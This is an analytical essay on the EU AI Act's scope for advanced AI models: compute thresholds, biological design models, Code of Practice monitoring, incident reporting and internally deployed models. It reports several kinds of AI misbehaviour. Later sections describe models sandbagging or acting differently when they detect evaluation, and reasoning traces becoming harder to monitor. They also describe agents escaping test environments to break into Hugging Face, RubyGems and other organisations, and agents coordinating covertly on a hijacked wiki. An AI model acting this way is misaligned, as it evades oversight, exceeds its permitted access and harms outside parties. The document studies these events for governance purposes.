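*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest, so a researcher can try out thousands of candidate proteins on a computer before making any. The three versions have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the larger two are available only through an interface with safety filters.

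To judge the danger, they divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They conclude that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests, and turning it into a weapon. They call this judgement subjective, and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the risk. An attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and considerable skill. The case is therefore more useful for judging what the law covers than how likely an attack is.

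The law is ambiguous about ESM3. The model has more than a billion parameters, which one recital treats as a sign of generality, and it performs several different tasks, but all of them concern proteins. Another recital gives text, audio, images and video as examples of generated content. The Commission's guidelines resolve the ambiguity against including ESM3. Their indicative test for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. According to the guidelines, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other medium gives it such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines list a model trained specifically to model physical systems as an example of one outside the rules.

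ESM3 may also fail the guidelines' computation test. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the rule of thumb used above gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for their figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. Their number fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If it does belong to that version, then the smallest version, which anyone can download and run without filters, falls below 10^23, the lower of the EU's two compute figures.

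Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission may consider when it designates a model. Legislators therefore seem to have considered biology, but the criterion applies only if the model first counts as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, and they think the same gap could exist for other biological models, such as AlphaFold.

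The Commission could narrow the gap fairly easily. Its guidelines are not binding, they call for a case-by-case assessment, and the Commission can rewrite them without a delegated act. A court might accept that a model able to do most kinds of protein work shows "significant generality", but that would be much harder to argue for a model that did only one thing, even superbly. A transformative system confined to chemistry and materials research could therefore fall outside the Act.

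### When a model loses its status but not its risk

Another weakness of the definition is that the Act's standard is relative, so critics can object that it is a "moving target". A model can drop out of the class when a rival releases something better, even though its own abilities, including any ability to help someone make a weapon, have not changed.

The European Commission accepts that a model's status may change over time, both because technology progresses and because society may adapt to more advanced models. The argument from adaptation is fair for some risks. When AI first produces convincing fraudulent emails, banks and their customers are unprepared, but after a few years they may have better filters and habits. Strict duties on one provider also achieve little once many models have the same ability. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines take years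 to develop and distribute, and a competitor's new release does not speed that up.

An older model that loses its systemic-risk status could lose safeguards just as more people are building products on it. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duty to monitor their models after release or report serious incidents. These providers also have no duty under Article 55 to protect their models against theft.

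So far this has been mostly theoretical, because the threshold has stayed at 10^25 and older models above it keep the presumption. Raising the threshold would make it practical. The Commission could designate the older models one by one, but it would have to show that their capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of frontier models, which would get harder each year.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) similarly see no reason why mass manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only if it comes from the most advanced models. In finance, where the idea of systemic risk developed, researchers look at how failures spread between institutions, and a modest-sized bank can start a crisis if enough others depend on it. By analogy, a smaller model deeply embedded in critical infrastructure might deserve more attention than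 a huge one that few people use. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, handles this better. It applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and those duties still apply to a platform when a larger one appears.

Their idea of systemic risk is broad enough to include discrimination and large-scale factual errors by chatbots, and a regulator that tried to address all of it could lose sight of the most extreme dangers. But the objection to the words "most advanced" holds even for someone who cares only about those dangers. Suppose one company's model can automate most research, and two years later ten smaller companies have models that can do the same. By then the leader has a more capable model, and the smaller companies' models are no longer among the most advanced. A relative definition would then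 put less scrutiny on a transformative capability as it spread.

### Whether the threshold can be repaired

Defenders of the threshold usually reply that it is only a first filter. It is useful as a filter because a provider can calculate training compute before the run ends, when there are no capabilities to test, and the figure does not depend on anyone's choice of benchmark. Providers can use rebuttal to remove models caught by mistake, and the Commission can designate dangerous models that the threshold misses.

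The defence works better for models above the compute threshold, because their providers must notify the Commission and have a strong incentive to argue for release from the systemic-risk classification. A provider below the threshold must also notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities, but without agreed benchmarks it has to judge that for itself. The Commission could supply benchmarks by delegated act under Article 51(3), but if the February note is accurate, it chose to postpone similar work. A threshold that misses models needs a good second check, and the EU has been slower to develop one than to review the threshold.

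A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady and manageable. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But the threshold would depend on the size of one company's training run, which the company may keep secret, and the law would commit regulators to a threshold that keeps moving.

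Capability criteria are more closely tied to what people fear than training compute is. A regulator could ask whether a model gives real help to a novice working with a pathogen, or can carry out a month of research unaided, however much compute it took to train. Such criteria would cover efficient models and continue to cover old ones. They are also expensive to apply, open to dispute, and usable only once the model exists. The most workable arrangement is probably to use training compute as an early trigger for notification, and fixed capability tests to determine which providers have the full duties and for how long.

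A more general objection is that a law should not name a technical quantity at all. Under the principle of technology neutrality, part of EU law since the telecommunications reforms of 2002, legislators should regulate what a technology does and let the market choose the technology. Laws written this way should last longer because they do not depend on a particular technique. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy invoked this principle to oppose the proposed tiers for general-purpose models, arguing that the Act should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

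The history of the bill suggests that a purely use-based law would have been out of date on the day it took effect. By departing from technological neutrality and regulating models directly, the legislators widened the Act's scope and made it more future-proof. This is a much better argument for the chapter on models than for the compute threshold in it, because a fixed amount of training compute, or a test based on language, excludes some of the technology again as techniques change.

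The Commission can fix much of this on its own by changing the compute threshold, adding benchmarks and rewriting its guidelines so that language is no longer close to a requirement. It has less freedom over the comparison with the "most advanced" models, because that wording is part of the definition in Article 3, which only the Parliament and the Council can amend. If the Commission adopted a fixed capability test by delegated act, the test would be open to challenge as soon as a provider could show that its model had fallen behind the most advanced ones.

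## Continuous monitoring and what it can detect

The definitions and the compute threshold determine which companies have to look for danger, but finding it in time depends on monitoring. The argument that the rules can scale holds only if monitoring works, because officials can adapt rules only to problems they know about.

"Monitoring" can mean three activities. Monitoring a model means testing it and watching how it behaves, from training until its provider retires it. Monitoring incidents means collecting reports of what went wrong, so that a regulator can see patterns across companies. Monitoring the field means measuring how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

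Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made an early case for government monitoring of AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that traditional governance struggles to keep pace with AI, so governments should fund their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Governments could then notice strategically important capabilities as they emerged.

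The EU has focused its monitoring on models and incidents, and companies do most of it. The AI Office can test a model itself, but it mostly receives the companies' findings.

### The cycle in the Code of Practice

The detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The chapter turns Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks into a procedure. A company first writes a framework, a standing document that explains how it manages these risks. It then takes each model through a cycle:

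1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for others and write scenarios of how each risk could come about.
2. It evaluates the model with state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones that might reveal behaviour nobody predicted. Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, using at least the skill that a realistic attacker would have. At least 20 working days is an appropriate period for most tests.
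3. It decides whether each risk is acceptable by comparing the results with risk tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin for faulty tests and later improvements.
4. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards, such as filtering the model's answers or limiting access to vetted users, and assesses the model again. It may not go on developing, releasing or using the model until the risk is acceptable.
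5. It sends the AI Office a report by the day of release. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion fail. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
6. It watches the model after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. It also gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
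7. It reassesses the risks when something important changes.

A company can skip outside evaluators in step 2 if it looked early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The AI Office can also let a company acting in good faith deliver its full report up to 15 working days late if it sends a shorter version at once.

The Code's procedure is much more concrete than Article 55. It requires a provider to stop at a certain level of risk, but each provider sets that level itself and justifies it to the AI Office. Two providers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models, and both might comply with the Code.

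### When a company has to look again

The Commission told Soares that providers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Between full assessments, a company runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training compute, after a set time, or when more users get access.

A company must repeat the full assessment and update its report once it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more computation when the model answers, new kinds of use, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the earlier tests were misleading. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. For other triggers, the Code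 requires only that it finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

Two fixed intervals act as a backstop. A company must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The company must also review its framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to doubt the framework. The review must cover how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following year.

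### Whether the cycle keeps pace

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and just over 3.5 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By February 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

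The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. In the same publication, METR found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are close to four months. *When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives that figure, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) gives 4 to 4.5 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. METR's 89-day figure is probably a little too short, because a correction to its method in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

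The estimates lead to very different amounts of growth between one check and the next:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 4.1 times | 17 times |

Suppose a company writes its framework when its best model can complete 12-hour tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, then by the time the annual review is due, its best model will be able to complete 96-hour tasks, which is more than two weeks of full-time work.

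This comparison makes the Code look slower than it is. Time horizons double every four months mostly because companies release new models, and each new model needs a full assessment before release, whatever the date of the last report. The six-month interval matters mainly for improvements to an existing model, such as better tools or more computing time per task. A company must reassess the model for those too, but it may not immediately notice what its customers have added.

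The 12-month interval is more worrying. The framework contains the risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and the company's forecast of when it will reach the next one. After eightfold growth, a model might pass several tiers before the company reconsiders whether the tiers make sense. The Code requires an earlier review if a model's capabilities are likely to change in a way that materially affects its risks. A careful company would therefore review its framework sooner, but a less careful one could argue that it had seen no reason to.

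The Code also sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), the drafters expected the chapter to cover five to 15 providers at a time. If each had one leading model, the six-monthly updates would produce 10 to 30 reports a year, on top of those for new models and new risks. Staff could read that many, but finding mistakes in them would be harder.

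### When the tests stop working

Continuous monitoring assumes that someone can still measure what models can do, and in 2026 METR's tasks began to reach the limit of what they could measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks take more effort to write and check, and collecting a human baseline for a task of several weeks takes several weeks.

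A ceiling like this is a serious problem for a regime that relies on measurable tiers. If a company's top tier is the ability to do a month of research unaided, or about 160 working hours, a test that stops at 16 hours cannot distinguish a model that has just passed the ceiling from one that is about to reach the tier. Getting from 16 hours to 160 takes 3.3 doublings, which is about 10 months at METR's fastest rate, 13 months at one doubling every four months, and 21 months at the rate since 2019.

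Such an extrapolation is fragile, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and few employers would accept a 50% success rate. But it suggests that, unless better tests arrive, a company could go a year or more without reliably measuring how far it is from a transformative capability.

Tests can also mislead if a model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

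A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem if the model then behaves differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that this sometimes happens. Models took fewer covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, when they were aware of being tested. A good result can therefore mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Both studies used models from 2025, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at recognising tests.

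The Code covers this problem in its definition of deception, which includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, known to researchers as sandbagging. It requires companies to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. If those techniques are not good enough, a company can do everything the Code requires and still get a wrong evaluation result.

Another check is to read the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The Code lists this as a way of monitoring a model after release, and gives outside evaluators access to the chain of thought where one is available. But in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank cep notes that many leading researchers regard the method as a "fragile opportunity", because training can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI reported that the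 reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor.

The Code gives less legible model reasoning as an example of a change that a company should describe to the AI Office, but no measure in the Code requires the company to keep the reasoning legible. The AI Office could therefore learn that one of its better sources of evidence was deteriorating and have no specific rule to prevent it.

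### What a company must report after an incident

Incident reports can reveal problems that the tests missed. Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office an initial report within a set time of learning that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
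| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting deadline starts to run once there is a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also search for incidents, including in media and police reports, research papers and social media posts. To encourage openness, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty.

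The deadlines are short, but the company first has to decide whether an incident is "serious". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Code leaves the criteria open and gives providers some leeway. The Commission's 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems and, as the law firm Freshfields points out, does not address the separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

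That draft would need changes to serve as a template for AI agents. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system causes each event. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and reduced the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. No single program needed to malfunction for this to happen. The Code lists collusion between models as a source of risk, but its incident reports focus on one company's model and the harm that followed.

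The rules are also weak on near misses. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its model, and the AI Office may then learn of it from the updated report. But the two-to-15-day reporting deadlines apply only after harm or a breach, even though a near miss is the best chance to act before anyone gets hurt.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

In May 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI got into RubyGems, an online library of software for the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that Ruby Central, the organisation that runs the library, stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its agents had only used the platform to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

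The public learned of OpenAI's part in this on 11 September, when independent security researchers published their account. They alleged that the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this allegation. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). By then, the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with the company.

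Euractiv and Soares both say the Act required the missing report. That is probably the better reading, but it is open to dispute because the most natural category, a serious cybersecurity breach, has a deadline in the Code but is not on the Act's own list of serious incidents. If RubyGems did fall into that category, OpenAI missed the five-day deadline even if we count generously from the researchers' publication. That deadline would have been 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article.

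OpenAI did report the more serious break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July, so Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in the Hugging Face case but may not require one in future cases.

An episode on a German-language wiki shows how much the rules can miss. OpenAI's agents spent two months on the dormant site, publishing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning the agents had acted in ways their makers did not intend.

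Reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that the company had not. But The Next Web and PYMNTS, a news site that relied on Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report. The Commission would not give the date. A late filing would explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check because companies send these reports only to the authorities.

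The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki does not fit neatly into any of the Code's incident categories. There may have been no serious breach or measurable harm. But for anyone worried about transformative AI, agents that coordinate for two months on somebody else's website are an important warning, and a reporting duty that depends on harm can miss it.

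### What imperfect monitoring is worth

Supporters can reply that flawed evidence is better than none. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's contacts with companies have also produced some early information. Officials said in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about hacking incidents before making them public (CNA, *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*).

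Soder and Prović expect the Code to give the AI Office its first view of how the leading companies manage risk. They also think the reports and incident logs could become a record of which risk assessments proved predictive. Prović works at the AI Office, but their point is good. For example, companies must estimate when they will reach their next risk tier, so in a few years officials could compare those estimates with what happened and learn whose forecasts and which tests to trust. If a regulator began collecting this record only when AI was already automating research, it would have no time to learn from it.

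The record will systematically omit incidents, though, because it contains only those that a company noticed and judged serious enough to report. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen acknowledged the problem in Lisbon in November 2026. She said the Commission had received incident reports but did not have an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

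Stricter reporting deadlines would solve only part of this problem, because a company cannot report evidence it does not have. The AI Office also needs sources that do not depend on the provider, such as outside evaluators, security researchers, staff who raise concerns and its own measurements of the field. Without them, it could mistake a lack of reports for a lack of incidents, which might be worse than knowing that it lacked information.

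The reply therefore shows that monitoring is worth having, which few critics deny. The argument for scaling holds only if monitoring also gives a warning early enough for someone to act on it. In 2026, outside researchers publicized both the RubyGems and wiki incidents months after they happened. Both could still count as early warnings of something worse if they lead to better safeguards. When ECO asked what would follow, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible.

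## Models still in testing or used only inside the company

The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the market. It is unclear whether a company that trains a very capable model and gives it only to its own staff must assess the model, report incidents or give the AI Office access.

Models still in testing or used only inside the company are the hardest case for the Act's scope, and this case matters more for transformative AI than for chatbots. A chatbot earns money only if outsiders use it, but a model that could do most research might be worth more to its maker as a private tool. Even a company that meant to sell such a model would probably use it internally first.

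Researchers call this internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025; last revised May 2026), a legal commentary, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If time horizons double every four months, a two-month lead means the internal models can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long, and a six-month lead about 2.8 times. The gap could grow, because companies also use their best models to build the next ones.

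### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two OpenAI models powered the agents, and more than 700 agents took part, according to ECO. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

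At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes this to a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, that left a model connected to the real internet instead of a simulation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model.

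The mixture matters legally because Anthropic is clearly the provider of Opus 4.7, a commercial product, at least from the day of its release. The internal models had no release from which to date the companies' duties. Product law usually assumes that a dangerous thing reaches people because somebody supplied it, but nobody had supplied OpenAI's research model to Hugging Face.

Both companies made their disclosures just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". OpenAI and Anthropic could object to fines for something that happened before the Commission could impose them. That objection looks fairly weak, because the duties had already applied for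 almost a year and the Commission can also examine what the companies have done since August.

### How the Commission responded

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission, which had sent many providers general requests for information in August, was now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

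Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent more questions on Friday, 6 November. The office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had happened, and which models had behaved in this way. She added that other companies had also had incidents.

Accounts of the two rounds differ slightly. Virkkunen described the earlier requests as general questions about outside testing and monitoring, and the November questions as specific to incidents. Euronews and Bloomberg reported that the Commission was already asking in October about the break-ins. Either way, more than three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the detailed questions in November.

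The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and afterwards helped write some of the AI Office's questions to the companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. The panel's members had been in post only since June, so this is modest evidence that the Act's new bodies can contribute expertise to a live case.

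The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that staff were assessing the replies. The Commission had not found either company in breach of the Act.

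Bloomberg's sources also indicated that, despite the Act's exemptions for research, the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would shift attention from the model that escaped to the company's handling of the risk. The Commission would still have to show that the company had a duty to assess that model at the time.

### What "placing on the market" means

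Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union", which fits an in-house tool quite well. Placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and most people would not describe a company's use of its own model that way.

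Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares in September that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model its maker is still testing. A carmaker that crashes a prototype on its own track has not put a dangerous car on sale. By analogy, a laboratory that tests an unreleased model has not yet triggered the law.

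Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. Pistillo sets out two ways to reach that conclusion. One is to read "commercial activity" broadly. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's law on deforestation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI also list some uses for internal processes as examples of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

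He finds the other route more persuasive. A company that uses a model for serious work normally builds it into a system that has access to code, data and computing power. Under recital 97, if a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Since putting into service includes the provider's own use in the EU, the model behind an in-house research agent could fall under the Act.

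This argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Recital 97 is also ambiguous. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission would rely on that statement against a company claiming the exemption.

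Another weakness is that the system has to be for the provider's own use in the EU, which Pistillo thinks could include use by staff in a European office. A company might then avoid the rules by restricting its best internal model to staff in California, which would not make the model safer. The Act can also apply under a separate provision if people in the EU use a system's output, but that provision covers systems and does not mention general-purpose models.

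Pistillo also points out that excluding internal general-purpose models could have the odd result that the Act covers an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but exempts one built on the company's most capable model. This makes less practical difference than it seems, because most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring, and a system that writes code for AI researchers would probably have few of them. The duties that matter for such a tool are in Article 55, and they apply to the model.

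### The exemptions for research and testing

Even if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, a company can invoke the exemptions for research. According to Constantin, lawyers Euronews consulted think these exemptions put testing outside the Act's scope.

Their best argument is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. A cybersecurity evaluation of an unreleased model is testing in the ordinary sense. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research models and prototypes, which supports the same argument.

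The evaluation group Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) more narrowly, as exempting only work done before any internal or external deployment, such as planning an experiment or training the model. On this reading, tests are no longer exempt once the company's staff are using the model in their jobs. For the model at the centre of the Hugging Face incident, a court would then need to know whether OpenAI was already using it for ordinary work when the test began.

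Article 2(8) also does not protect testing in real-world conditions. This exception fits an accident badly, even one that involved Hugging Face's real systems. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and an agent that escapes from a simulation is not taking part in a trial that anyone intended. The exception was apparently meant for companies that try out a product on the public.

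The separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers systems and models that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this is narrow. One of the recitals distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and a model that improves a company's commercial models seems to be product-oriented. He bases the distinction on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which regulates scientific work more lightly if it is done under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year. Under REACH, developing a production process in a pilot plant counts as product-oriented. By the same standard, a deliberately flawed model that researchers train in order to study deception would count as scientific research, but a large group of agents improving the company's training methods would not.

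The comparison is helpful, but a company could choose a different one. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that followed this approach might exempt much of what an AI company does. Either way, a general-purpose model would be unlikely to meet the "sole purpose" condition if the company also used it for legal work or customer service.

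Articles 52 and 55 are harder to reconcile with the market-based view of the Act, because they may require a provider to notify the Commission and assess risks while a model is still in training. These duties would achieve little if the Act exempted everything before release. Defenders of the market-based view can reply that the duties apply to models on their way to market. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts that the Act can apply before a sale.

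### When the duties start

The Commission's position is that a provider's duties run from the start of pre-training until the model is retired. This fits Article 55 well and makes sense for safety, since a company that waited until release to check for dangers would already have exposed itself and others to them.

But the statement concerns only when the duties for a covered model begin, which Pistillo distinguishes from which models the Act covers. A company could accept that duties for a future product start during training and still deny that they apply to a model it never intends to sell.

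Another possible position is that the Act applies once a model under test affects the EU market, which would give the EU an obvious reason to step in. The AI Office's question to OpenAI and Anthropic about effects in the EU is consistent with this position but does not commit the Commission to it, because such effects would be relevant evidence on almost any reading of the law.

The two positions are hard to reconcile. If the duties begin with pre-training, a company must assess the risk of a break-in before one happens, and it can be in breach even if nothing goes wrong. If the Act applies only once the model has an effect in the EU, the company had no duties until the break-in, so the Commission could hardly blame it for failing to prevent one. The Commission could demand a report and repairs afterwards, but the theory Bloomberg's sources described, that the company failed to assess risk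 during research, holds only if its duties began before the break-in.

They could be made compatible if the duty began with training, and an effect in the EU served as evidence that the duty was relevant there and as a reason to give the case priority. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports this reading because it includes reasonably foreseeable harm as well as actual harm. An official who adopted it could no longer describe the effect as the moment when the law starts to apply.

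### Four cases

The table shows how four readings disagree in particular cases. The market reading covers a model only if the company releases it in the EU. The in-house reading follows Pistillo's argument from recital 97. The life-cycle reading interprets the Commission's statement as broadly as possible, so it includes models the company will never release. The effects reading requires an effect on the EU market.

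| Case | Market reading | In-house reading | Life-cycle reading | Effects reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal model harms a firm in the EU | Not covered | Covered if the company uses the model in the EU | Covered | Covered once the harm occurs |
| An internal model harms only a firm elsewhere | Not covered | Covered if the company uses the model in the EU | Covered | Not covered |
| An internal model helps build a model later sold in the EU | Only the later model covered | Both covered if the company uses the internal one in the EU | Both covered | Only the later model covered |
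| The company never sells the model, and it causes no incident | Not covered | Covered if the company uses the model in the EU | Covered | Not covered |

The Commission has its best chance of persuading a court if an internal model harms a European firm, because the harm is local and the market reading would leave the AI Office with no role. The firm would have other legal options, though perhaps not many. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

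The main flaw in the effects reading is clearest when the harmed firm is outside the EU. If two companies made the same mistake in containing a model, only the one whose agents happened to reach a European server would have broken EU law. That rule would be poor at preventing harm, since a company cannot know in advance where an escaped agent will go. The argument for the rule is that one American firm's break-in at another is mainly a matter for American authorities. Hugging Face is an American company with users around the world, so even the best-known incident might belong in either of the table's first two rows, depending on what the companies told the AI Office in November.

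The case most relevant to transformative AI is an internal model that helps build a commercial one. Even under the market reading, the AI Office learns something about this use, because a company that follows the Code must report how a model has been used, including in developing other models, and how the company plans to use other AI to improve it over the next six months. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But the company does not have to submit the report until the day it releases the commercial model, after the internal model has already helped build it.

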